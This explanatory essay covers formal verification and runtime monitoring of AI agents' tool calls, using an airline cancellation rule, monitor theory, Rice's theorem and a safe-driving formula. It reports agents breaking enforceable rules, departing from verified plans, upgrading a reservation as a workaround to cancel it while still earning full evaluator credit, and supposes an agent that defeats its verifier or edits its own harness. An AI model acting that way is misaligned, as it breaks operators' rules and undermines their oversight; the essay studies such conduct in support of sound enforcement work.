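# Can the rules for AI agents be written precisely enough to prove compliance?

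## What does it mean to prove that an AI agent follows a rule?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system obeys a precisely stated rule. Engineers have applied it for decades to software whose failure could do serious harm, such as the kernels at the core of operating systems. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by choosing actions and seeing the result of each before choosing the next. An agent that serves an airline's customers can change the airline's records, and some of those changes are hard to undo. The airline may want to rule out certain actions altogether, not just make them rare.

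### An airline agent and its trace

A widely used example comes from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a collection of simulated customer-service tasks for testing agents. In the airline tasks, a simulated passenger writes to an agent that can look up, book, change and cancel reservations. Suppose a simpler agent can look up a reservation, check whether any flight in it has been flown, and cancel and refund it.

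A language model only produces text. To cancel a reservation, it writes a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, such as `Cancel-Resv` and the reservation number RES123. The ordinary software around the model, known as the harness, carries out or refuses the request and returns the result to the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness by four elements: the loop, the tool interface, the management of what the model reads, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks.

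The control mechanisms matter most for proof, because a rule can be in either of two places. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, separate the instructions that a model reads from the permission rules that a harness enforces. A model may ignore an instruction, but it cannot override the harness's refusal to carry out an action. The airline rules in *τ²-Bench* are all instructions, and the policy document given to the agent states that the booking software does not check them. As a result, an agent in this benchmark can cancel a flight that has already flown, as Hong, She and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*.

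The harness can also keep a record of every tool call in order, with its arguments and its result. This record is the trace. A passenger who asks to cancel RES123 twelve hours after booking might leave this one:

| Step | Tool | Argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Get-Resv` (look up) | RES123 | the reservation's details |
| 2 | `No-Flown` (check that no flight has flown) | RES123 | true |
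| 3 | `Hours-Diff` (time since booking) | booking time, current time | 12 |
| 4 | `Cancel-Resv` (cancel) | RES123 | cancelled |

Neither the passenger's words nor the model's reasoning appears in it.

### From an English sentence to a formula

The rule "never cancel a reservation if any of its flights has been flown" is ambiguous when a passenger misses the first flight, because the plane flew but the passenger didn't use that segment. The *τ²-Bench* policy refers to any portion of the flight having "been flown", while its predecessor, *τ-bench* (2024), also refers to segments "already used". A formal version of the rule has to specify whether a missed flight prevents cancellation.

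He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, a system that checks agents' plans and actions against formal rules, write the rule as a formula over traces. With the notation slightly simplified, it is:

∀ c : `Cancel-Resv`. ∃ c′ : `No-Flown`. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", ≺ means "comes earlier in the trace than", and ∧ means "and". The letters c and c′ stand for tool calls, and the name after each colon is the tool called. The term c.rid is the reservation number in call c, and c′.result is what call c′ returned, where "true" means that no flight has flown. The formula means that for every call that cancels a reservation, an earlier call checked the same reservation for flown flights and found none. The trace above satisfies the formula, with step 4 as c and step 2 as c′. The formula would be false if step 2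 were missing or had a different reservation number.

The formula is close but not equivalent to the English sentence, because it refers to a recorded check rather than to the flights themselves. An agent can satisfy one and violate the other if `No-Flown` returns a wrong answer, or if a flight takes off between the check and the cancellation, since ≺ sets no limit on the time between them. In their experiments, He and colleagues used a longer version, which also requires the agent to look up the reservation and the check to cover the flights listed there. That guards against a check on the wrong flights, but not against a wrong answer or a takeoff after the check.

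A rule in this form is a specification, which any given trace either satisfies or violates. The flown-flight rule is also a safety property, a rule that something must never happen. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines this precisely. An execution that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair the breach. If an agent cancels a reservation without the required check, checking afterwards does not undo the violation. A liveness property is a rule that something must eventually happen, such as that every cancelled reservation eventually gets a refund. Any unfinished execution can still satisfy such a rule, so a refund that is missing partway through does not prove a violation. This difference largely determines which rules software can enforce while an agent is working. However, an agent's task does end, and He and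 colleagues check for unmet obligations at that point.

A runtime monitor, one of several kinds of program that work with specifications, checks each proposed tool call before it takes effect. The monitor in *Soteria* adds the proposed call to the trace so far and evaluates the formula on the result, which takes a pass through a short list but no theorem proving. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 too early, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message that the agent must run `No-Flown` first.

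An automated solver searches for values that make a formula true, or establishes that there are none. To prove that a plan obeys the flown-flight rule, the solver looks for a counterexample, which would be a reservation, booking time and check result that lead the plan to cancel without a passed check. If no counterexample exists, the plan obeys the rule. A solver may also run out of time without an answer. Proof checking is easier, because the checker takes a finished proof, from a person or a program, and only confirms that each step follows from the ones before. For the airline, the proof might show that the only branch leading to `Cancel-Resv` begins with a "true" from `No-Flown`. Much of the work on agents uses Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier turns a program and its rules into logical formulas and passes them to a solver.

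### Four things a proof can be about

"The airline agent provably follows the rule" could be a claim about the neural network, one plan the agent has made, the harness, or the policy file the harness reads. These claims differ a good deal in how strong they are and how hard they are to prove.

A proof about the neural network would have to show that the model never requests a cancellation before a passed check, in any conversation a passenger could have with it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) argues that no existing method that works on the model itself can guarantee this. Testing the model with attacks gives evidence only about the attacks tried. Alignment training supports, at best, a claim about an assumed range of inputs. In each case, the guarantee depends on a property of learned behaviour that nobody can formally verify.

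A plan is far easier to verify. In *Soteria*, the agent writes its plan as a small program before it calls any tool. One example plan, for RES123, looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the passenger booked, and cancels if it was 24 hours ago or less. Dafny checks every path through the plan. The path that ends in a cancellation contains no call to `No-Flown`, so nothing can serve as c′ in the formula, and the system rejects the plan and has the agent repair it.

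Such a proof covers one plan, so it is useful only if the agent follows that plan. He and colleagues tested an agent on 50 airline tasks using GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. When they gave it plans that had gone through verification but turned the monitor off, it broke at least one rule on 20% of the tasks, either because it departed from its plan or because the verifier had been unable to prove that the plan followed every rule. With the monitor on, it broke no rules.

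A proof about the harness does not depend on the agent's cooperation. It would show that the harness never sends a cancellation to the booking system unless the trace contains a passed check, whatever the model requests. Moon and Varshney proved rules of this general kind, though not the airline's, for a small agent framework called PocketFlow. Their proof covers every action the model could request, so a similar proof for the airline would still hold if the airline replaced the model.

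Many harnesses are general-purpose programs that read their rules from a separate policy file, and a harness may perfectly enforce a bad policy. But if the policy is formal, one can prove things about it too. The *τ²-Bench* policy first bans cancelling flown trips. After the word "otherwise", it lists four conditions, any one of which is enough for a cancellation: the passenger booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the passenger's insurance covers the reason. If someone dropped the "otherwise" while formalising this list, business passengers could cancel trips they had already half flown. A solver searching for a flown reservation that the policy allows the agent to cancel would find the mistake at once. The test scenarios in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) show why the exact conditions matter. Passengers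 in these scenarios relabel an accidental booking as a change of plans or keep insisting, but neither tactic makes a reservation eligible.

Most work on agents has gone into plans, harnesses and policies. Moon and Varshney's survey of earlier efforts lists generated policy code, rule-based monitors and interpreters that track where data flows, all of them outside the model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, excludes the verification of neural networks unless it bears on an agent's plans. This is partly because a harness is conventional software with source code, and a plan or policy in a formal language has an exact meaning, while a network is a very large set of learned numbers, and no particular part of it corresponds to the flown-flight rule. Companies also replace their models every few months, so a proof about the old network would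 probably be useless for the new one.

A proof about the harness shows that a forbidden cancellation will not go through, but the agent could still attempt one or fail to tell the passenger the truth about what happened.

### Proofs, tests and failure rates

Testing means running the agent on chosen cases and observing what it does. Hong and colleagues ran agents on 50 airline tasks with the rules given only in the prompt. In 52% of the runs with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the agent broke at least one rule that software could have enforced. With the later GPT-5, the figure was 20%, and another 10% of runs were undetermined. Today's models may well do better.

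Suppose one of them completed all 50 tasks without a breach. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%. Five thousand clean runs would lower that bound to about 0.06%, which could still mean 600 wrongful cancellations a year for an airline that handles a million. The bound also holds only for passengers who behave like the simulated ones. Hong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on medical-records tasks, where it broke an enforceable rule in 23% of ordinary runs. On a separate set of tasks, in which the simulated users tried to cause a violation, it broke one in 62% of runs.

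Moving the checks into the harness reduced the rate to zero in every setting. Unlike the other rates, this zero follows from how the harness works. The harness blocks every call that fails a check, so the rate would still be zero with a worse model or a more cunning passenger.

Testing can prove that a function is correct if it has finitely many possible inputs, because one can try them all. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes this exception to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's claim that tests reveal the presence of bugs and never their absence. The airline's cancellation decision is such a function if one treats it as depending on five yes-or-no facts: whether any flight has flown, and whether each of the four permitting conditions holds. Of the 32 possible combinations, 15 should allow the cancellation and 17 should refuse it. A program that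 gets all 32 right is correct, but nobody can test all possible conversations with passengers this way.

A proof shows only that a rule holds if certain assumptions hold. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and its developers publish the assumptions behind it. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the hardware and, in the version for ARM processors, about 340 lines of low-level code that the proof assumes to be correct. For the airline, the assumptions would include that `No-Flown` returns "true" only when no flight has flown, that the agent has no other route into the booking database, and that the verifier has no relevant bug. Together, such assumptions are usually called the trusted base. Ordinary tests remain useful because they run the real `No-Flown` and may expose a fault that the proof assumes is absent.

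### Three separate questions

Whether we can prove an agent's compliance depends first on whether the rule can be written in a formal language. The flown-flight rule translates fairly well, since the check and the cancellation both leave entries in the trace. But the same airline policy also forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the passenger explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues observe that somebody still has to interpret what counts as an explicit request, since no tool call records whether the passenger made one.

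Once a rule has been written formally, the next question is whether anyone can prove that the plan or the harness complies with it, what assumptions the proof requires, and how much effort it takes.

The last question is whether the written rule is the one people wanted. One run that He and colleagues examined shows that this question can remain open even when the other two have good answers. A passenger asked to cancel two reservations. The agent, running without a monitor, upgraded one to business class and then cancelled both without checking for flown flights. The benchmark's evaluator, which compares the final database with the expected one, gave full credit. A monitor would have caught the missing check, but the upgrade is harder to judge. He and colleagues call it a workaround that the policy does not permit, yet *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of ambiguous rules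 in agent benchmarks, quotes policy clauses that let passengers change cabin on any unflown reservation and cancel any business one. If the agent had checked for flown flights and looked up the upgraded reservation again before cancelling it, that cancellation would have satisfied both of the formulas that He and colleagues wrote for cancellations. Someone at the airline would have to decide whether to allow upgrading a reservation in order to cancel it.

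## What must be true of a rule before compliance can be proved?

The flown-flight rule can be written as one line of logic once somebody decides how to treat a missed flight. The compensation rule cannot yet be written this way because nobody has defined what counts as an explicit request. Software engineers knew about this difference between rules long before AI agents existed. They have good formal specifications for very little besides compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating-system kernels.

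### Why a compiler has a specification and a browser does not

Mike Dodds, who plans verification projects for clients, tries to explain the pattern in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay for the software company of that name. Useful formal specifications, in Dodds's experience, often share five marks:

- They are mathematically clean, so a fairly simple set of notions is enough to write them.
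- They are easy to reason about, so people can study the specification instead of the system.
- They are encapsulated. A clear boundary separates the inside of the system from the outside, and the specification describes what happens at that boundary.
- Designers and users broadly agree that the system should match them.
- They are stable, so a small change to the system doesn't force a large change to the specification.

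A compiler, which translates source code into machine code, does well on all five. Its specification is roughly that the translated program must behave as the original does. Researchers have already built a verified compiler, CompCert. Dodds thinks they could also verify GCC, a much larger compiler in everyday use, if someone paid an absurd amount of money, because everyone would know what they had to prove. Nobody could begin to verify a web browser such as Chrome, because no formal account exists of what a browser should do. Dodds suspects that nobody can write a precise and coherent one with today's tools.

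The document format PDF has a well-maintained standard, a huge stock of examples and many independent readers, yet for most files in a large collection, nobody can say whether they are valid. Galois spent several years formalising the format in SafeDocs, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, and built a new language for the purpose. The resulting specification matches neither what real PDF readers do nor what the team thinks they should do. The mismatch arises because people blame the software when a file won't open, so every PDF reader repairs faulty files, each slightly differently.

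An agent that talks to airline passengers is much more like a browser than a compiler, but a rule doesn't have to describe the whole system. Dodds gives the example of the borrow checker in the programming language Rust, which guarantees that a program makes no memory errors but doesn't restrict what else the program does. The flown-flight rule is similarly narrow. It forbids one sort of cancellation, and writing it doesn't require formalising good customer service. Even for a rule this small, people still have to agree on what it should allow. Dodds describes asking clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour and hearing that they had never thought about the situation.

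Specialists disagree about what "specification" covers. In *Specification Engineering*, Chechik, Kang and colleagues report on a September 2025 seminar where some participants reserved the term for descriptions of expected behaviour, while others would have applied it to nearly any software artefact, including code. The participants decided it was more useful to discuss a specification's properties, such as whether it can be analysed. For proof and enforcement, much depends on whether a program can detect a breach, and the theory on that question is fairly exact.

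### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the system

Many rules combine a safety property, which forbids something, with a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single executions can be split into one of each. For the rule that every cancelled reservation gets exactly one refund, the safety part is that no reservation gets a second refund, and the liveness part is that a first refund eventually arrives. In general, the safety part allows every execution that could, at each point along the way, still have gone on to satisfy the rule, and the liveness part adds the requirement that it does.

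Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a system and stop it. The argument has three steps. The monitor sees only the execution in front of it, so the rule must give a verdict on each execution separately. It can't see the future either. If the trace so far is unacceptable, the monitor has to stop the system there, even if a later step would have put things right, because the system might halt before reaching that step. A trace that has broken the rule must therefore stay in breach whatever follows. Finally, the monitor has to act after finitely many steps, so every breach must show up at some finite point. Together these conditions amount to the definition of a safety property, which in symbols is:

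¬P(t) ⇒ ∃i. ∀u. ¬P(t[1..i] · u)

Here P(t) means that trace t obeys the rule, ¬ means "not", ⇒ means "implies", and t[1..i] · u is the first i steps of t followed by any continuation u.

Schneider's standard example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states: it starts in "no file read yet", moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, and then blocks all sending. But the rule works only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including, in Schneider's words, those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Similarly, an airline that formalises "cancel" must cover every way of cancelling.

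Such a monitor can't guarantee that a refund is paid. It can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop. Similarly, a harness can stop an agent from closing a conversation until a cancelled reservation has been refunded. This version of the refund rule is a safety property and is easy to enforce, but an agent that stalls forever would satisfy it without ever refunding the passenger.

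A rule with a deadline, such as "refund within seven days", is also a safety property, because anyone can see on the eighth day that it has been broken. But a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the agent, because the deadline will pass anyway. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor that works by halting the program could enforce the limit if it were a number of execution steps, but not if it is in seconds. So a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, and sometimes that isn't enough. The monitor must also control the event that would break the rule.

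### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor like the one in *Soteria* lets the agent try something else instead of stopping it. Schneider considered such monitors and concluded that they enforce no more rules than monitors that stop the agent. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that monitors can enforce additional rules by holding actions back.

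An edit automaton is a model of a monitor that can suppress actions a program attempts and insert others. It simulates each step, keeps the steps in a queue, and releases them once the whole sequence obeys the rule. Databases process transactions in much the same way. Suppose an airline requires every cancellation to come with a refund. A cancellation without a refund breaks the rule, but the agent's next call may fix that, so a monitor that can only halt the agent has no good moment to do so. An edit automaton holds the cancellation until the agent requests the refund and then sends both. If the agent never requests the refund, the booking system never receives the cancellation.

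Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any rule that meets three conditions. A program must be able to tell whether any given finite trace obeys the rule, doing nothing must be acceptable, and an endless execution must obey the rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings obey it. The last condition excludes some reasonable rules, such as one requiring that every cancelled reservation eventually be refunded. Suppose an agent always cancels the next reservation before it refunds the previous one. Every passenger eventually gets a refund, but after the first cancellation at least one refund is always outstanding, so the automaton can never release all the actions it has queued.

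The larger obstacle in practice is that many actions can't be delayed. In Ligatti and colleagues' example of email, a monitor can't simulate sending a message, wait for the reply, check whether the program misuses it, and then take the message back. Agents depend heavily on such exchanges because they choose each step after seeing the result of the last. Although a harness can queue a refund, it can't get a passenger's answer while the question is still in the queue.

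### Rules that compare one run with another

Another reason compliance with some rules can't be proved is that a single trace doesn't always show whether the agent broke them. For example, an airline might forbid its agent to reveal one passenger's bookings to another. If the agent writes out a stranger's name and flight number, it has clearly broken the rule. But if it writes only "I can't give you that seat", whether it has revealed anything depends on what it would have written if the other passenger's booking had been different, and the trace doesn't record that.

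*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines such rules in general terms. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each of which is itself a set of traces. The paper's main example is noninterference, a computer security rule that secret users' actions must not affect what public users see. For every trace the system can produce, it must also be able to produce one with no secret inputs and the same public events. A limit on average response time over all runs is another example, because a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast. A rule that an agent must treat passengers alike regardless of nationality is also a hyperproperty.

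Removing possible behaviour from a system never breaks a safety property, but it can break a rule about secrets. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. The program complies because its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original could do, but it reveals the secret every time.

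A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one. Much like Schneider's rule on files, it could block every message to a passenger after the agent has looked up someone else's booking. This would stop later messages from leaking what the agent looked up, but it would also block many harmless messages. The alternative is to prove compliance from the program's code. Clarkson and Schneider found that a method long used for safety properties also works for hyperproperties whose breaches show up in a fixed number of finite traces, if it is applied to several runs at once.

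### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks, is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. Undecidable means that no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer for every program. "Never cancels a flown reservation" is such a property. People often cite the theorem as showing that nobody can verify an AI system.

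*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains the reason with an adversarial agent. Suppose a verifier judged every program correctly. Someone could then write an agent that runs the verifier on the agent's own code, cancels a flown reservation if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if it is "unsafe". The verdict is wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

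The argument applies only to a verifier that must judge arbitrary programs, including hostile ones, and must always answer. Engineers can give up either requirement. They can let the verifier answer "not proved" for some programs that are fine, which the programmer then rewrites. They can also design the program so that it can be checked. Melo and colleagues propose starting from components with proofs and joining them only in ways that preserve the property. They also propose a filter that tests each output of a model and replaces a bad one with a harmless default. The combined system is safe by construction, whatever the model outputs, provided that the model always finishes and someone has specified the test. A runtime monitor works on the same principle.

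Monitoring also gets around the theorem more directly. Ligatti and colleagues cite a result by Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett showing that monitors with access to a program's text can enforce strictly more rules than any analysis done in advance. An advance analysis has to cover everything the program might do, whereas a monitor only has to check what it is about to do. For example, no algorithm can decide for every possible agent whether it will ever request a forbidden cancellation, but a monitor can easily recognise the request when it arrives.

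Programmers can help with proofs in advance by writing down the facts that the proof will need, as they often do in Dafny. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, makes precise the common belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking proposed ones, and proves versions of Rice's theorem for both tasks.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that such measures don't extend to truly general systems. Melo and colleagues consider only machines that halt, and Gumbau Mezquita replies that this permits a verdict only on one fixed system at one moment. If the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can determine in general whether a certificate for today's version will hold for the next one. Only systems that have stopped changing their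 behaviour can have certificates that last. On this view, filters and sandboxes each sacrifice some generality, speed or exactness.

Most of this can be true without undermining a proof about tool calls, because the proof covers the harness, which stays the same when the model changes. The objection does apply if the agent can edit its own harness. Schneider's theory already assumes that it can't, since a monitor can't enforce a rule if the program it watches can overwrite it. Fox (2024) doubts even the general impossibility claim, arguing in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem does not always settle whether traits such as being moral or contained are decidable.

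### A worked success: keeping a safe distance

Software that learns from data has no specification, but the setting where it is used sometimes supplies one. Chechik and colleagues include a talk by the computer scientist Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who gives the examples of a critical dose for a drug and a critical distance for a car. The car example has been worked out in more detail. Traffic law requires drivers to take reasonable care, which includes not driving into the car in front. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns the rule about the car in front into a formula, as part of a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, and wanted an alternative to test driving. By their estimate, showing statistically that a car causes at most one death in a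 billion hours would take some 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the software would mean starting again.

They define a distance as safe by imagining the worst that the rear car has to allow for. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can for the whole of its reaction time, and only then brakes, with at least a guaranteed minimum force. If it still stops in time, the distance was safe. The smallest such distance is:

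d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b_min is the weakest braking the rear car guarantees, and b_max is the strongest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while it reacts. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

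A rear car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) behind a car travelling at 20. The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its reaction time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. The rear car covers 12.5 + 0.375 metres while it reacts and reaches 26.5 metres per second. It then needs up to 26.5² / 8 = 87.8 metres to stop, while the front car needs at least 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 12.5 + 0.375 + 87.8 − 25, or about 76 metres.

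Adding the model's "proper response" turns the formula into a rule for driving. When the distance stops being safe, the car may continue for its reaction time, accelerating by no more than a, and must then brake by at least b_min until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that a car following this rule never hits the car in front is by induction. The car starts at a safe distance. If the distance later becomes unsafe, the gap at that moment is still just large enough for the proper response to work, by the definition of d. The car therefore returns to a safe distance or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe.

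The rule has most of Dodds's marks, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose its definitions with proof in mind. A car can respond to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits. They point out that a small, sensible-looking addition could make this impossible. If the front car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies the model, uses positions along the lane instead of positions on a map, which leaves simple linear equations. The rule also works as a monitor. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) studies a design in which any driving software can control the car until the distance becomes unsafe, and then a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response.

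The mathematics leaves open which numbers to use, and they matter a great deal. Changing one assumption at a time in the example above gives these distances:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 76 m |
| The front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 81 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 101 m |
| The rear car reacts in 1 second | 100 m |
| The rear car guarantees braking of 6 m/s² | 46 m |

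Each row contains a judgment about how people should share a road. A high value for the front car's braking protects against more drivers and more kinds of emergency, but it makes the rear car drive more cautiously. At the extreme, the rear car has to treat everything ahead as if it were standing still. A low value keeps traffic moving, but a driver who brakes harder than expected may be hit. The same value helps determine who is to blame, since a rear car that kept its distance and responded properly is not at fault under the model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't claim to know the right values and argue that regulators should set them.

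Real road conditions make it harder to choose a safe following distance. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated this distance for two cars both travelling at 25 metres per second. The results range from 1.4 metres, when the rear car brakes far better than the front one, to 727 metres, when the rear car may be on ice and the front car is not. Always keeping the worst-case distance would make the car useless on a dry day. The researchers suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow regions and proving safety within each, but the car could still be wrong about which region it is in.

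Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula misses some collisions, and they added a second case to cover them. The original formula compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough if the rear car brakes less strongly than the front one, as the original proof assumes. Suppose the front car is slowing from 20 metres per second at 4 m/s². The rear car, travelling at 30 metres per second, holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula requires a distance of 21.25 metres between them, but that distance shrinks by 23.5 metres before the rear car becomes the slower one, so the cars collide before they reach the stopping points that the formula accepts.

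### No vehicles in the park

The safe-distance rule replaces "reasonable care" with a few numbers, but many legal terms can't be replaced this way. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, first in a 1958 article and then in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought that all general words have a core of settled cases and a fringe where the word's meaning alone doesn't settle whether it applies. He called this open texture. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that a rule's purpose matters even in the core, and asked whether the rule would forbid mounting a working army truck in the park as a war memorial.

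Translating the rule into logic doesn't settle the borderline cases. A programmer can list the kinds of vehicle, but someone will eventually arrive on something the list omits. Or the programmer can leave "vehicle" undefined and have a park keeper decide each case, but then the program's answer is only as reliable as the keeper's, even though the logic is exact.

People who have turned statutes into programs have relied heavily on the second method. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues translated a large part of a 1981 British statute into rules a computer could apply. The act's opening provision translates almost word for word. It makes a person born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect a citizen if, at the time of the birth, a parent was a citizen or was settled in the country. The program can work through long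 chains of such conditions. But the act also requires things like "good character" and "sufficient knowledge" of a language, and someone has to tell the program whether a person meets those requirements. Other provisions hold "unless the contrary is shown", such as the one that treats an abandoned newborn as having a qualifying parent. Conclusions drawn from these provisions may have to be withdrawn when new evidence appears.

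Catala is a more recent programming language for tax and benefit law, which Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko described in *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (2021). Lawyers and programmers go through a statute together and write the code for each provision next to its text. Statutes usually state a general rule and then list exceptions, often many pages later, and Catala has this structure built in. If two exceptions apply to one case and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict. Merigoux and his colleagues formalised French family benefits, among other laws, and found a bug in the official implementation.

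Benefit law suits this treatment because much of it already describes a calculation, but the calculation depends on terms that are not numerical. Another of the Catala examples is an American tax provision that exempts up to $250,000 of a single owner's profit from selling a home, provided it was the owner's principal residence for at least two of the previous five years. Adding up the years is easy, but someone with two houses may have to argue with the tax authority about which one was the principal residence. The formal version does not settle that question, but it shows exactly where the answer enters the calculation. In tax law, officials and courts can settle it. No one could settle such disagreements for the PDF project, and the makers of PDF readers could all go on repairing files in their own ways.

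### A checklist for agent rules

These results suggest five conditions that a rule must meet to be enforced through an agent's tool calls. The table applies them to the flown-flight rule and the rule against offering compensation unless the passenger explicitly asks.

| Condition | Flown-flight rule | Compensation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Observable terms: each term refers to something in the trace | Yes, the check and the cancellation are both tool calls | No, the offer and the request occur only in conversation |
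| Visible breach: a finite trace is enough to show it | Yes, at the first cancellation without a passed check | Only if the harness records the messages as well |
| Decidable check: a program can always reach the right verdict on a trace | Yes, by going through a short list | Not until someone defines "explicitly" |
| Agreed boundary: people agree which actions the rule covers | Mostly, though a change that removes every flight from a booking might count as cancelling | Vouchers count, but a waived fee might count too |
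| Authority: someone can settle the wording | The airline, which has to decide about missed flights | The airline, which has to decide what counts as asking |

A rule that fails can sometimes be rewritten to pass. For example, the airline could forbid its agent to issue a voucher until the passenger has submitted a request form. The trace would then record both events, so the compensation rule would be as easy to check as the flown-flight rule. But a passenger who complained and never found the form would get no voucher, and the airline would have to decide whether it intended that.

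## Why is an agent's interface easier to specify than its user's intent?

A request form for vouchers moves a fact out of the conversation and into the trace, and most provable rules for agents depend on the same move. The airline's engineers chose the agent's tools and fixed the type of each argument, such as a reservation number or a sum in dollars. This fixed set of typed actions is the agent's action interface, and it supports a short argument:

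1. Every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through the interface.
2. The rule refers only to actions, their arguments and the state that the harness records.
3. The harness can therefore decide on each request as it arrives, and a proof can cover every request that the interface allows, whatever led the model to make it.

Proving that an agent complies with a policy doesn't require a theory of how the model works. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), enforcing a policy with guarantees requires writing it in a language with exact meaning, usually in terms of a well-defined set of actions.

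Typed calls give an agent's interface a defined vocabulary, but user intent has none. Suppose a passenger writes "get me home by Friday, nothing too early", and the agent books a 6 a.m. flight. The call contains a valid reservation number, a real flight and the correct fare. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes typed calls as the most legible interface an agent has, but adds that a technically successful call can still violate a preference the user never stated. The airline could add a field for the earliest acceptable departure, but the passenger may also care about the airport, the connection or the price.

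The airline's engineers decided what `Cancel-Resv` does, and anyone in doubt can read the code. But someone has to find out what "too early" means to the passenger, who may not know before seeing the options. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" cause the same trouble in security policies because their meaning depends on context. Researchers often assume this problem is solved. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, for example, assumes that the policy faithfully represents what the user wants, though it assumes nothing about how the model reasons.

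### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

Moon and Varshney formalized the interface argument as a theorem. They compare their approach to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control fails.

In the Dafny code, the language model is a method with no body. Its declaration specifies that it returns an `Action`, but not how it chooses one. Dafny therefore has to allow for every value of that type at every step, a technique that verification researchers call havoc. The proof applies equally to a well-trained model, a model under an attacker's control and a random-number generator.

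The harness is a labelled transition system, which has these parts:

- a set of states, one of which is the starting state
- the set of actions that the model can request
- a set of boundary events, which are what the harness actually does to the outside world, such as sending a cancellation to the booking system
- a set of transitions, each of which means that if the model requests action a in state s, the harness may produce event e and move to state s′.

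Actions and events are separate because the harness can refuse a request, which produces an event with no outside effect. The rule is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy, so it limits what the harness does, while the model can still request anything.

The proof uses two of these systems. One is an abstract model of the harness, simple enough that its obedience to the rule is easy to prove. The other describes how the harness really works, with its data structures and shortcuts. A refinement relation connects them by pairing states of one with states of the other, and it must meet three conditions:

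- **R1.** The two starting states form a pair.
- **R2.** From any pair, whatever step the harness takes, the abstract model can take a step with the same action and a matching event, and the two new states again form a pair.
- **R3.** If the abstract step obeys the abstract model's rule, the matching harness step obeys the harness's rule.

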